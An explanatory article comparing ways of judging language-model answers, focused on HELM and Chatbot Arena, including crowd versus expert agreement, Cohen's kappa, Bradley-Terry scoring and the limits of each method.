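# Human preference benchmarks for AI models: HELM, Chatbot Arena and expert comparison

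## What HELM and Chatbot Arena are, and who can judge an answer

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. Many benchmarks work like a school exam, in which each question has a known answer and a program counts how many a model gets right. But much of what people want from a language model, such as advice, a summary or a letter to the council, has no single correct form, so someone has to judge the answer. HELM and Chatbot Arena are two of the best-known projects for comparing language models. The HELM team at Stanford University gave every model the same fixed tasks and scored the results mostly by formula, with people judging a small part of the output. Chatbot Arena, which started at the University of California, Berkeley and is now called Arena, asks members of the public which of two answers they prefer. Strictly speaking, only Chatbot Arena is a human preference benchmark.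 Other evaluators pay specialists to compare answers or use another AI model to do it.

### Four ways to score two replies

Suppose a tenant asks two AI models, "My landlord is selling the flat and my lease has eight months left. Do I have to move out?" One replies in three sentences that the buyer usually takes over the lease along with the flat, so the tenant can probably stay but should check the lease for a clause that lets the landlord end it on a sale. The other gives a longer reply that is nicer to read, with headings, sympathy and a packing checklist, but it tells the tenant that the sale ends the lease, which is wrong in most places.

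An evaluator who wants to score these replies by formula first needs a person to write a reference answer to compare them with. A common formula is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and turns its length into a score between 0 and 1. Say the reference is "A sale does not end the lease". The sentence "A sale does end the lease" shares six words with it in order and scores about 0.92. "Your tenancy continues under the new owner" shares only the word "the" and scores 0.14, although it is right. The evaluator could instead use a multiple-choice question (does a sale end the lease, yes or no?). That would test the legal point exactly, but not whether the reply was clear or warned the tenant about the clause.

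In *Language Models are Changing AI*, the post that launched HELM, Bommasani, Liang and Lee describe a case of this in news summarization. Models fine-tuned on two standard summary datasets did well on ROUGE-L, but human raters put them below models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt. The raters also thought the reference summaries were worse than the ones the models wrote, so a high ROUGE-L score meant similarity to a poor reference. This is good evidence against scoring summaries by word overlap, but it has little bearing on tasks where the answer is a number or a date.

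In a crowd vote, the person who asked the question judges the replies. The tenant sees both side by side and clicks on the one they think is better. The tenant knows best what they wanted to find out, but they asked because they don't know the law, so the long reply could easily win.

A housing lawyer would spot the error in about a minute. The evaluator could ask the lawyer which reply is better, or supply a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "explains that the buyer normally takes over the lease" and "tells the tenant to look for a clause about a sale". Either way, somebody has to find the lawyer, check their credentials and pay for their time. A second lawyer may also weigh the same faults differently.

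The last kind of judge is another AI model. The evaluator sends it the question and both replies, with instructions, and asks for a verdict. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, already described using OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of human judges as the recent trend, and named two benchmarks that did so, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. An automated judge is quick and isn't affected by boredom. Whether it catches the mistake about the lease depends on how well it handles housing law, and, like the crowd, it may be biased toward long, friendly answers.

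### HELM

HELM stands for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released it in November 2022, when developers each chose their own test data. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, for instance, had no test dataset in common. Bommasani and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations on the same 16 core scenarios (HELM's term for a use case with its own test items). They measured accuracy and six other qualities, such as fairness and efficiency. They did nearly all of the scoring with formulas and used human raters where they found formulas inadequate, chiefly for summaries and for a test of how well models could write disinformation. HELM later added AI judges. The datasets that Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists for the current software include WildBench, a collection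 of hard requests from real users on which an AI model grades the replies.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023 as a free website. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. A visitor who can't decide can keep chatting with both models until one seems better. To keep the vote blind, Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or a company by name. The ranking is based entirely on these votes, without an answer key or rubric.

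By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes on more than 50 models in Chatbot Arena. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%; no other language reached 2%. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single exchange.

Chiang and colleagues classify benchmarks by whether their questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether they score answers using known right answers or preferences. HELM's core scenarios are a fixed set with mostly known answers, while Chatbot Arena uses fresh questions and preferences. Programming contests on the site Codeforces combine new problems every week with definite right answers, and AlpacaEval combines a fixed list of questions with a model that judges the answers in place of people. If a benchmark's questions have leaked into the models' training data, the problem is with the questions, and a different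 judge would not fix it.

### Comparing and rating

Chatbot Arena collects pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better or calls a tie. The alternative is absolute rating, where the rater sees one answer and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 10. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison because they saw no way to hold tens of thousands of strangers to one marking standard. Two people might give the same reply a 7 and a 4, but both can say which of two replies they prefer. However, a comparison shows only which answer is better, so a model can win with a bad answer if its opponent's is worse. The "both are bad" button recovers a little of that missing information.

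A crowd rater is an unvetted member of the public who votes on answers, usually to their own prompts. An expert rater is someone the evaluator has recruited and checked for professional or doctoral-level knowledge of the task. Which term applies depends more on the rater's relation to the task than on the kind of person they are. For example, a housing lawyer who asks Chatbot Arena for a cake recipe is a crowd rater.

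The simplest summary of many comparisons is the win rate, the share that a model wins against a stated opponent or set of opponents. A model that wins 60 comparisons out of 100, loses 30 and ties 10 has a win rate of 60%, or 65% if ties count as half a win, so readers need to know which convention a table uses. The choice of opponent matters even more. Chiang and colleagues matched models of similar strength more often, because those pairs need the most votes to tell apart. This lowers a strong model's raw win rate, because it faces other strong models more often. Chatbot Arena therefore ranks models by a score from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of the opponents.

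### Why 70% agreement is less than it sounds

When two raters judge the same comparisons, the agreement rate is the share on which they give the same verdict. Researchers use it constantly, to argue that crowds can replace experts or that an AI model can replace both. It is easy to overrate. Imagine that a housing lawyer and a crowd rater each judge the same 100 pairs of replies from models A and B, with no ties allowed:

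| | Crowd rater prefers A | Crowd rater prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer prefers A** | 35 | 15 |
| **Lawyer prefers B** | 15 | 35 |

The lawyer and the crowd rater agree on 35 + 35 = 70 of the 100 pairs, but some of that agreement could be chance. If the crowd rater had tossed a coin without reading the replies, the two would still have agreed on about 50. A rater who saw what the lawyer saw in 40 pairs and guessed on the other 60 would also agree with the lawyer on about 70, because about 30 of the guesses would match by luck.

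Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Multiplying the two raters' shares for each verdict and adding the products gives the chance agreement. Here each rater prefers A half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

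The chance level is not always 50%. Suppose model A is much stronger, and both raters prefer it in 80 pairs out of 100. They could then agree on A in 65 pairs and on B in 5, which is 70% again. But two raters who each picked A at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pairs, so kappa falls to about 0.06 and the agreement is almost no evidence that the raters see the same things. Ties lower chance agreement. If both raters use all three verdicts equally often, chance agreement is only a third, and 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.55. An agreement rate that leaves out ties therefore can't be compared directly with one that includes them.

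Kappa can fall to zero or below when nearly all the verdicts are the same, even if the raters rarely disagree, so a careful study also reports the plain agreement rate. Neither figure shows whether the raters are right. Two crowd raters who always choose the longer reply will agree on the lease question and every other, which gives a kappa of 1. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that someone made a mistake, since one tenant may want a quick answer and another may want every option laid out.

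### Where the two projects stand in late 2026

According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Volunteers look after the code as time allows, and the leaderboards stay online but will receive no new evaluations. Anyone who wants HELM results for a newer model has to run the software themselves.

Chatbot Arena began as a project of LMSYS, a research collective that also built the open chatbot Vicuna. It moved to its own site in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and its Berkeley researchers turned it into a company the following spring (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). The company's legal name was Arena Intelligence Inc., and its brand was LMArena until January 2026, when it shortened the brand to Arena.

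The public site is free. The company makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells detailed performance analysis to businesses and AI developers. The company also ranks some of these developers' models. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put annualised revenue at $100 million in June 2026. That figure projects sales at the time over a full year, but customers pay by use, so actual revenue may differ. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), a report on the investment site HedgeCo.Net.

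In *$100M in eight months*, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, described a newer product, Agent Arena, which measures whether models complete long tasks and how often they make things up. The text leaderboard, which descends directly from Chatbot Arena, still counts preferences.

Published totals for Arena's votes differ widely. Constantin wrote in June 2026 that users had submitted more than 10 million side-by-side comparisons, while Angelopoulos reported more than 82 million votes on the same day. The larger number almost certainly covers every medium, because in January LMArena had already reported 50 million votes since the previous May across text, images, video, search and web development. In mid-November, Arena (2026) showed 32,025,912 votes on its image editing leaderboard alone. The text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes for 427 models on 22 November.

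It is less clear what the smaller number counts. It can't be the number of votes behind the text leaderboard, which still had fewer than 10 million votes five months later. Angelopoulos also mentions more than 10 million monthly visitors in the post, and confusing visitors with votes would explain the discrepancy, but that is a guess. The 9.2 million figure is the relevant one for anyone reading the text ranking.

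Each of the four ways to judge the tenant's two replies has serious defenders. Some trust the crowd, because users know what they need. Others prefer fixed tasks with separate measures, because anyone can rerun them. Others favor automated judges, which can grade more answers than any group of people could. And some hold that only a person who knows the work can say whether it is good. They disagree about five questions: what crowd votes reward, whether an overall ranking predicts quality on a particular task, how easily that ranking can go wrong, what expert judgement costs, and when a model can grade in an expert's place.

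## The case for crowd votes

Supporters of crowd votes argue that exam-style tests miss differences that matter to users. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two models a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply when the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, buys bonds. One was LLaMA-13B, which Meta had trained only to continue text, and the other was Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. Both answered correctly that it increases. The follow-up question asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations, while Vicuna wrote a short paragraph each on loans, prices and jobs. A test with only the first question would have rated the models equally, though almost anyone would rather use Vicuna.

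The example also shows that a judge can miss a factual error. Vicuna's paragraph on loans links the bond purchases to higher mortgage rates, when they normally push rates down. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the pair, and it described Vicuna's answer as accurate. An ordinary reader could easily have made the same mistake.

### What the crowd brings

Users write the questions on Chatbot Arena, so a developer can't train a model on the answers in advance. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* tested how new the questions are, using 355,575 battles (Arena's word for single comparisons) from May to December 2024. It used an OpenAI model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two prompts as duplicates if their lists were similar enough. About 75% of each day's prompts had no match on any earlier day, and fewer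 than 1% matched a question in a popular benchmark.

Many of the repeats were greetings or well-known trick questions that users like to try on new models, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". A developer could prepare for those, so Arena's public code gives less weight to the most repeated prompts. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) reports that this cut one set of 1.8 million votes by about 7%. Fresh prompts are a good defence against memorised answers, but a developer can still train a model on the kinds of prompts that Arena users write.

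The users also know what they wanted. Arena argued in 2023 that feedback from people using a chatbot for their own purposes gives "the most direct signals" of its quality. This argument is most convincing when there is no fact to check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations that users had rated on another platform and found that most were about topics such as recipes, travel, feelings or moral questions. If someone asks for a recipe and prefers the simpler one, an expert has little basis for overruling them.

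A crowd vote needs no rubric either. In one battle that Chiang and colleagues describe, a user pasted in a multiple-choice biology question. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama-2-13B gave the same option and explained it over three paragraphs. A student in a hurry would prefer the first answer, and a student revising for an exam might prefer the second. Anyone writing a rubric would have to decide in advance which student's preference to follow.

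Because the vote is blind, a company's reputation can't influence it. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes don't affect the ranking.

Finally, Arena doesn't pay its voters, who instead get free access to models that might otherwise cost them money. The Berkeley students who later checked a sample of votes needed 3 to 5 minutes per vote. At that pace, paid raters would need between 460,000 and 770,000 hours to produce the 9.2 million votes behind the text leaderboard. Running the models still costs money, and in the early days sponsors such as Kaggle and the investment firm a16z supported the project.

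*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical paper mainly about private testing by developers, grants that platforms such as Chatbot Arena are effective at gathering real prompts and feedback in large numbers. But the users of these platforms are not necessarily a cross-section of the public. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models.

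### From prompt to counted vote

Arena's current rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least one of the two models in every battle to be publicly available, and both in at least a fifth of battles. The remaining battles can include an unreleased model under a codename, which is how developers test privately on Arena. After each vote, the site draws a new pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. A public model joins the leaderboard once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

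Since September 2025, Arena has removed the votes of users whose voting looks arbitrary, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. An early version of such a filter compared each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Chiang and colleagues tested it on 25 users who had typed nonsense or repeatedly sent "hi", and on 25 ordinary users. At the stricter setting, it wrongly flagged only one ordinary user but missed 12 of the 25 users it was meant to catch.

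In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from people who had come to chat with a single model. It turns 10% of those chats into battles. These battles have longer and harder prompts, with more coding, but they introduced two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects for both when it calculates the scores.

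### The Bradley-Terry model

Arena first ranked models with the Elo system from chess, which moves points from the loser to the winner after each game. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints Arena code in which a win between two equally rated models moves 2 points. Elo suits chess players, whose skill changes over the years, but its ratings depend on the order of the results. Many models on Arena are fixed versions, so an old vote on them is worth as much as a new one if voters' standards stay the same. In December 2023, when Arena had more than 130,000 votes, Chiang and colleagues switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and gives more stable scores.

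The Bradley-Terry model gives each contestant a score s, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance of winning:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

If two models have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding the same number to every score leaves the odds unchanged. The formula also implies that odds multiply. If A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 3 to 1 against C, then A should have odds of 6 to 1 against C.

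Suppose A wins 55 of 100 votes against B, B wins 80 of 100 against C, and no votes compare A with C. By raw win rate B comes first, with 62.5% to A's 55%, but only because B was also compared with C. The Bradley-Terry model puts A first. A's odds against B are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and B's odds against C are 4, so A's odds against C should be the product, 4.89, which is an 83% chance of winning.

Now the site collects 100 votes on A against C, and A wins only 74 of them. No three scores can reproduce all three results exactly, so the program looks for the best compromise by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each vote that users actually cast. The program multiplies these together and keeps the scores that make the product as large as possible. Those scores produce the following predictions:

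| Battle | Votes | Actual wins for the first model | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | 55 | 51.5 |
| A against C | 100 | 74 | 77.5 |
| B against C | 100 | 80 | 76.5 |

The result is easy to check by hand. At the best-fitting scores, each model's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, which here are 129 for A, 125 for B and 46 for C.

A's predicted win rate against B has dropped from 55% to 51.5%, even though nobody cast a new vote on that pair. A did worse than expected against C, and because A has only one score, that result lowers its predicted win rate against every model. This is reasonable if quality is a single quantity, but misleading if A is just weak at the kind of question people happened to ask when comparing it with C.

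The number of votes on each pair matters too. Suppose the site had shown A against B three times as often and collected 300 votes on that pair, again with 55% for A. The fitted scores would then match the A–B result more closely and the other two results less closely. To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues divide the weight of each vote by the probability that the site would show that pair. The 300 votes then count as much as 100, and the scores come out as before. The weights matter because the Bradley-Terry formula only approximates how people vote. If it described voters perfectly, every schedule of battles would lead to the same scores in the long run. The weights don't correct for who votes or what people ask.

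Arena can also add terms to the formula. For example, it corrects for voters who favour the left-hand answer by adding a constant to the gap for whichever model is on the left. It estimates this constant and the scores together from the votes. Style control, the adjustment for length and formatting, works the same way.

### Converting points to win rates

The public leaderboard multiplies Bradley-Terry scores by about 174 and adds a constant, so that they look like chess ratings. If C has 1,000 points in the example above, B has 1,205 and A has 1,215. On this scale a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and the formula becomes:

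P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Differences at the top of the leaderboard are usually small in these terms. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the company's open-source ranking code, includes scores for ten leading models based on votes released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first with 1,124 points and xAI's Grok 4 was third with 1,093. The 31-point gap means voters would have preferred Gemini in about 54 of 100 battles between the two.

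As with raw win rates, how ties are treated affects what these percentages mean. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a separate coding arena built on top of Chatbot Arena, counts both "tie" and "both are bad" as half a win for each side, so two equally good programs affect the scores in the same way as two equally useless ones.

### Margins of error and ranks

If model A wins 55 of 100 votes against model B, the two could easily be equally good, since 100 tosses of a fair coin give 55 or more heads nearly one time in five. Arena therefore publishes a confidence interval for each score.

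The usual way to calculate such an interval assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula is correct. Chiang and colleagues use a "sandwich" estimate, which remains valid for large samples when the formula is only roughly right. It combines how quickly the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values with how widely the actual votes scatter around the predictions. It is called a sandwich because the term for the scatter sits between two copies of the other term. They compared it with the bootstrap, which recalculates the scores many times on random resamples of the votes. In a replay of 213,576 real votes, the sandwich intervals were wider but more stable than the bootstrap's when there were few votes, and narrower when there were many.

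The founding paper set each model's rank at one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. Arena now gives each model a separate rank by score and a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks the intervals allow.

Grok 4 placed third among the ten models in the July 2025 votes, but that rank is much more precise than the votes support. Its interval ran from 1,078 to 1,108. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval was entirely above that range, so Grok 4 could have been as high as second. It could also have been as low as eighth, because seven of the other nine models' intervals reached above 1,078, one of them by less than half a point.

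Even the spread can be too narrow. LMArena calculated each of those intervals to have a 95% chance of containing that model's true score. With ten models, the chance that at least one interval misses is higher than 5%, and it grows as more models are added. Chiang and colleagues used wider intervals for their ranks, so that all of them would be right at once 95% of the time. Both kinds of interval account only for chance variation in which votes came in. If most voters share a bias, more votes will narrow the interval without correcting the biased score.

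### Choosing which pairs to show

Besides close contests, Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs with few earlier votes, since a vote on such a pair adds more information than a vote on a pair with thousands. Their rule shows each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its interval. If the weights are ignored, the 101st vote between two evenly matched models narrows the interval about eight times as much as the 401st.

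In a simulation based on real Arena scores, random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win matrix, the table of every model's win rate against every other model. Adaptive pairing reached the same precision with 4,400. The saving was much smaller for the leaderboard scores, which determine the ranking. Random pairing needed 17,200 votes and adaptive pairing needed 16,400. The scores already pool information from all the battles, so the choice of the next pair matters less.

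It is unclear how closely the live site has followed this rule. *Certified Corruption Budgets* notes that nobody has published the rule used for votes up to August 2024. The April 2026 rulebook describes a simpler system in which public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, though new and leading models get more battles.

### The 2024 check against fact-checkers

This statistical work is of little use if the votes are poor. To check them, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, faced either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They report a sample of 160 battles, probably for each opponent, since the published win rates all correspond to whole numbers of battles out of 160. They had graduate students at Berkeley, whom they call experts, judge the answers again without knowing which model had written which. The students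 were told to check facts carefully with tools such as search engines, and spent 3 to 5 minutes on each battle.

| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| **Crowd agrees with expert 1** | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| **Crowd agrees with expert 2** | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| **Experts agree with each other** | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| **GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, crowd** | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| **GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1** | 89.4% | 82.5% |
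| **GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2** | 86.9% | 89.4% |

The crowd and both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to each opponent, but the crowd preferred it by a smaller margin. On the public scale, the crowd's votes put GPT-4-Turbo about 254 points above Llama-2-13B, while the experts' votes put it 329 to 370 points above.

Chiang and colleagues write that the experts disagreed with each other mostly because the prompt had no single right answer, as with the biology question. They attribute the crowd's lower agreement with the experts mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The second explanation fits the Llama-2-13B battles better than the other battles, in which one expert agreed with the crowd more often than with the other expert.

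Crowd votes can rank models correctly even if some voters are careless. If 18% of voters had clicked at random and the rest had judged like the experts, a win rate of 88% would have fallen to about 81%, which is close to what the crowd produced. Random clicks pull every win rate toward 50%, but with enough votes they don't change the order of the models. This is true only if the errors don't favour one side. If voters who miss a mistake tend to pick the longer or friendlier answer, collecting more votes doesn't correct the bias. The 2024 check doesn't show whether voters' errors were random or biased, because GPT-4-Turbo was the better model in every battle.

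The agreement rates are also weak evidence, because both the crowd and the experts chose GPT-4-Turbo most of the time, which makes chance agreement high. In the battles with Llama-2-13B, the crowd and the first expert agreed 72.8% of the time. If there were no ties, two raters voting at random, but choosing GPT-4-Turbo as often as the crowd and the first expert did, would have agreed about 75% of the time. By the same calculation, Cohen's kappa for the crowd and the second expert was about 0.18 in those battles and 0.42 in the battles with GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the kappa between the two experts was only 0.16. These kappas are rough, because the paper doesn't report the number of ties, and any ties would raise them all. They suggest that the experiment is better evidence about which model wins overall than about whether a particular vote is right.

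The choice of models limits it further, because Llama-2-13B was a small open model from 2023 and many of its failures were easy to see. Today's leading models are much closer to each other, and their mistakes are harder to spot. The graduate students were careful fact-checkers, but nobody had matched them to the subject of each question. A student with a search engine may well find the error about the tenant's lease, but is less likely to find a subtle one in a contract or a treatment plan.

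### Later checks

Nobody appears to have published a comparable check of Arena votes on the leading models of 2026. The most direct later attempt is a hostile review by Surge AI, a company that sells human data labelling and competes with crowd voting for customers. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, a voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The examples are convincing, but the 52% is hard to interpret because Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. If there were only two possible verdicts, random votes would have agreed with the reviewers about as often as the real ones did.

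It also claims that voters skim the answers for two seconds, but offers no measurements. *RSI Arena* (2026), a small arena at a research conference in October 2026, counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and discarded votes from browsers that mostly failed this test. In the first round 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed the checks, and in the second 1,319 of 1,444. So hasty voting was common enough to need a filter even at an event for specialists, but most voters took long enough to read the answers.

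Studies of other platforms suggest that voters are usually sensible but sometimes badly wrong. A review of 133 community votes on *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about the scientific literature, found that 74% were clearly reasonable, 17% were debatable and 9% were incorrect. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found 12 responses with factual claims in its 50 conversations, 9 of which contained an error. In two cases the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. Both samples are small, but they support Chiang and colleagues' distinction between matters of taste, which the crowd judges well, and matters of fact, which it often doesn't check.

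The best result for the crowd comes from programming. Zhuo and colleagues asked two programmers, each with more than five years of experience, to rejudge 470 comparisons from their coding arena, with up to 10 minutes for each. The programmers agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time (kappas of 0.61 and 0.72) and with each other 83.2% of the time (kappa of 0.67), so the voters agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The models were also newer than in the 2024 check, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the explanation is that 15 of the voters were experienced volunteers with written guidelines, so this was not a pure crowd. Another part is that voters could run both programs before choosing, which often reveals a broken one. Mistakes in other kinds of answers can be harder to notice. For example, a tenant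 may not find out that advice about a lease was wrong until after moving out.

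## The case for fixed tasks and separate measures

If the tenant votes for the longer reply, Chatbot Arena records a win for the model that wrote it. The vote doesn't record whether the tenant liked the headings, the sympathy or the wrong legal advice, and nobody can work that out afterwards. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" argues that an evaluator should state in advance what a test covers, give every model the same items, report several measures side by side, and publish every prompt and reply, so that other people can break down the results.

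### What HELM measured

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) defines a scenario by its task, language and domain, where domain means the kind of text, who wrote it and when. Liang and colleagues listed the scenarios and measures they would ideally cover before choosing datasets, so that readers could see the gaps. For example, the first version covered only English.

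The finished benchmark had 42 scenarios. In the 16 core scenarios, the team tried to measure seven things:

| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | How often the model is right, by a formula that suits the scenario |
| **Calibration** | Whether the model's confidence is justified, so that answers it considers 70% likely are right about 70% of the time |
| **Robustness** | Accuracy after small changes to the input, such as typing errors |
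| **Fairness** | Accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect |
| **Bias** | For example, whether the model's text mentions one gender more than another |
| **Toxicity** | How often an automatic detector finds the model's text offensive |
| **Efficiency** | How much time and computing the model needs |

The other 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning or reciting copyrighted books. The team tested 98 of the 112 possible pairs of core scenario and measure. Earlier work had tested the average model on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96%.

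Separate measures can reveal problems that an overall score hides. In one scenario, models judge whether an online comment is toxic. Meta's OPT-175B was right about 51.3% of comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% of those that mentioned White people, so accuracy alone showed almost no gap between the groups. When the team made small changes to the comments, the figures fell to 8.8% and 24.3%. The model had to get every altered version of a comment right, so its score could fall below the 50% expected from guessing. This model is too inaccurate to moderate comments anyway, but a better one could have a similar gap that accuracy alone would hide.

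Separate scenarios help in the same way. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall, winning more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons. But in a test of deciding which studies belong in a systematic review, a task that matters to medical librarians, it scored 40.8%, while several other models scored 97.5%.

But HELM only partly supported the argument for measuring many things at once. Of its seven measures, accuracy, robustness and fairness were so strongly correlated that *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a cheaper successor released 13 months later, dropped the last two. It also dropped calibration, because the companies that controlled access to many newer models no longer revealed the probabilities needed to calculate it. HELM Lite tested only capabilities, and the team planned to cover safety in a separate benchmark.

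### The same prompt for every model

Small differences in how an evaluator asks a question can greatly change a model's score. In HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when it assessed each ending separately and 30.2% when the prompt listed all the endings together. If developers could choose their own format, each would choose the one that gave its model the highest score. The HELM team therefore gave all the models the same instructions and usually five worked examples, and repeated the tests with three different sets of examples.

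A common prompt makes scores comparable, but it can still suit some models better than others. With one wording, an Anthropic model scored 67.3% on a set of questions with source passages, while BLOOM's score fell from about 60% to 8.5%. In HELM Lite, GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it was worse at following formatting instructions, and some chatty models lost marks for right answers in the wrong form. Liang, Mai and colleagues defend this by arguing that a program reading the answer needs the right format, but they accept that a human reader wouldn't care. A crowd vote is a better test here if the model is meant to talk to people.

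Publishing the test items creates another problem, because developers can train models on them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment with "cheating" models, deliberately trained on the test sets of all ten HELM Lite scenarios. Developers can also train on test items by accident, if the text they collect from the web includes them. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues flagged the cases of this they knew of, but most developers had not disclosed enough about their training data for them to check.

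### From many scores to one ranking

Readers still want to know which model came first. The HELM team ranked models by mean win rate, which avoids averaging scores in different units, such as the share of exact answers and the amount of word overlap. In each scenario, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it outscores. The mean win rate is the average of those shares across scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) reports that HELM's core ranking is based on about 65,000 test examples.

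This avoids mixing units, but it makes a model's result depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | Law | Medicine | Translation | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 71 | 66 | 50 | 67% | 67% |
| **B** | 70 | 65 | 60 | 33% | 78% |
| **C** | 60 | 55 | 55 | – | 44% |
| **D** | 58 | 50 | 52 | – | 11% |

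With only A and B in the pool, A wins two of the three scenarios and comes first. When C and D join, A beats all three rivals in law and medicine but none in translation, which gives (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 67%. B beats two of its three rivals in law and medicine and all three in translation, which gives (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3 = 78%. B is now first, although neither model's answers have changed. If C and D had both scored below 50 in translation, A would have stayed ahead.

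The win rate also ignores the size of each win, so A's one-point lead in law counts as much as B's ten-point lead in translation. The average score reflects the size of each lead and puts B ahead from the start. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), which applies HELM's approach to medicine, reports both figures. Its nine models had average scores between 0.68 and 0.77, but their win rates ranged from 23% to 66%. GPT-4o's average was at least as high as those of two Claude models, but its win rate was 58%, compared with 63% for each of them. Someone who saw only the win rates could easily overestimate how much the models differed. The leaderboard in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) ranks models by their mean score instead.

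### Where formulas failed

To limit costs, the 2022 team had human raters assess summaries and disinformation from only six of the 30 models. It chose the six for their summarization scores on ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two texts share. This was an awkward way to choose because the raters' verdicts then cast doubt on ROUGE-2, though the six models also did well on other tasks.

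The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They read summaries of 100 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, which is based on BBC articles. Each article had 13 summaries: ten from general language models, two from models fine-tuned on the dataset, and the dataset's own reference summary. Three workers scored each summary's coherence and relevance from 1 to 5 and said whether it was faithful, meaning that everything in it followed from the article. The job paid 35 cents a task, based on a wage of $15 an hour. If each task covered one summary, the 7,800 judgements cost about $2,700.

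On XSUM, the reference summaries had a faithfulness score of 0.37 out of 1. The fine-tuned models scored 0.57 and 0.58, and OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 0.97 when given only an instruction. InstructGPT's score dropped to 0.77 when the prompt also included five reference summaries as examples. The references are the opening sentences of BBC articles, which often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. The model probably learned from these examples to add unsupported details.

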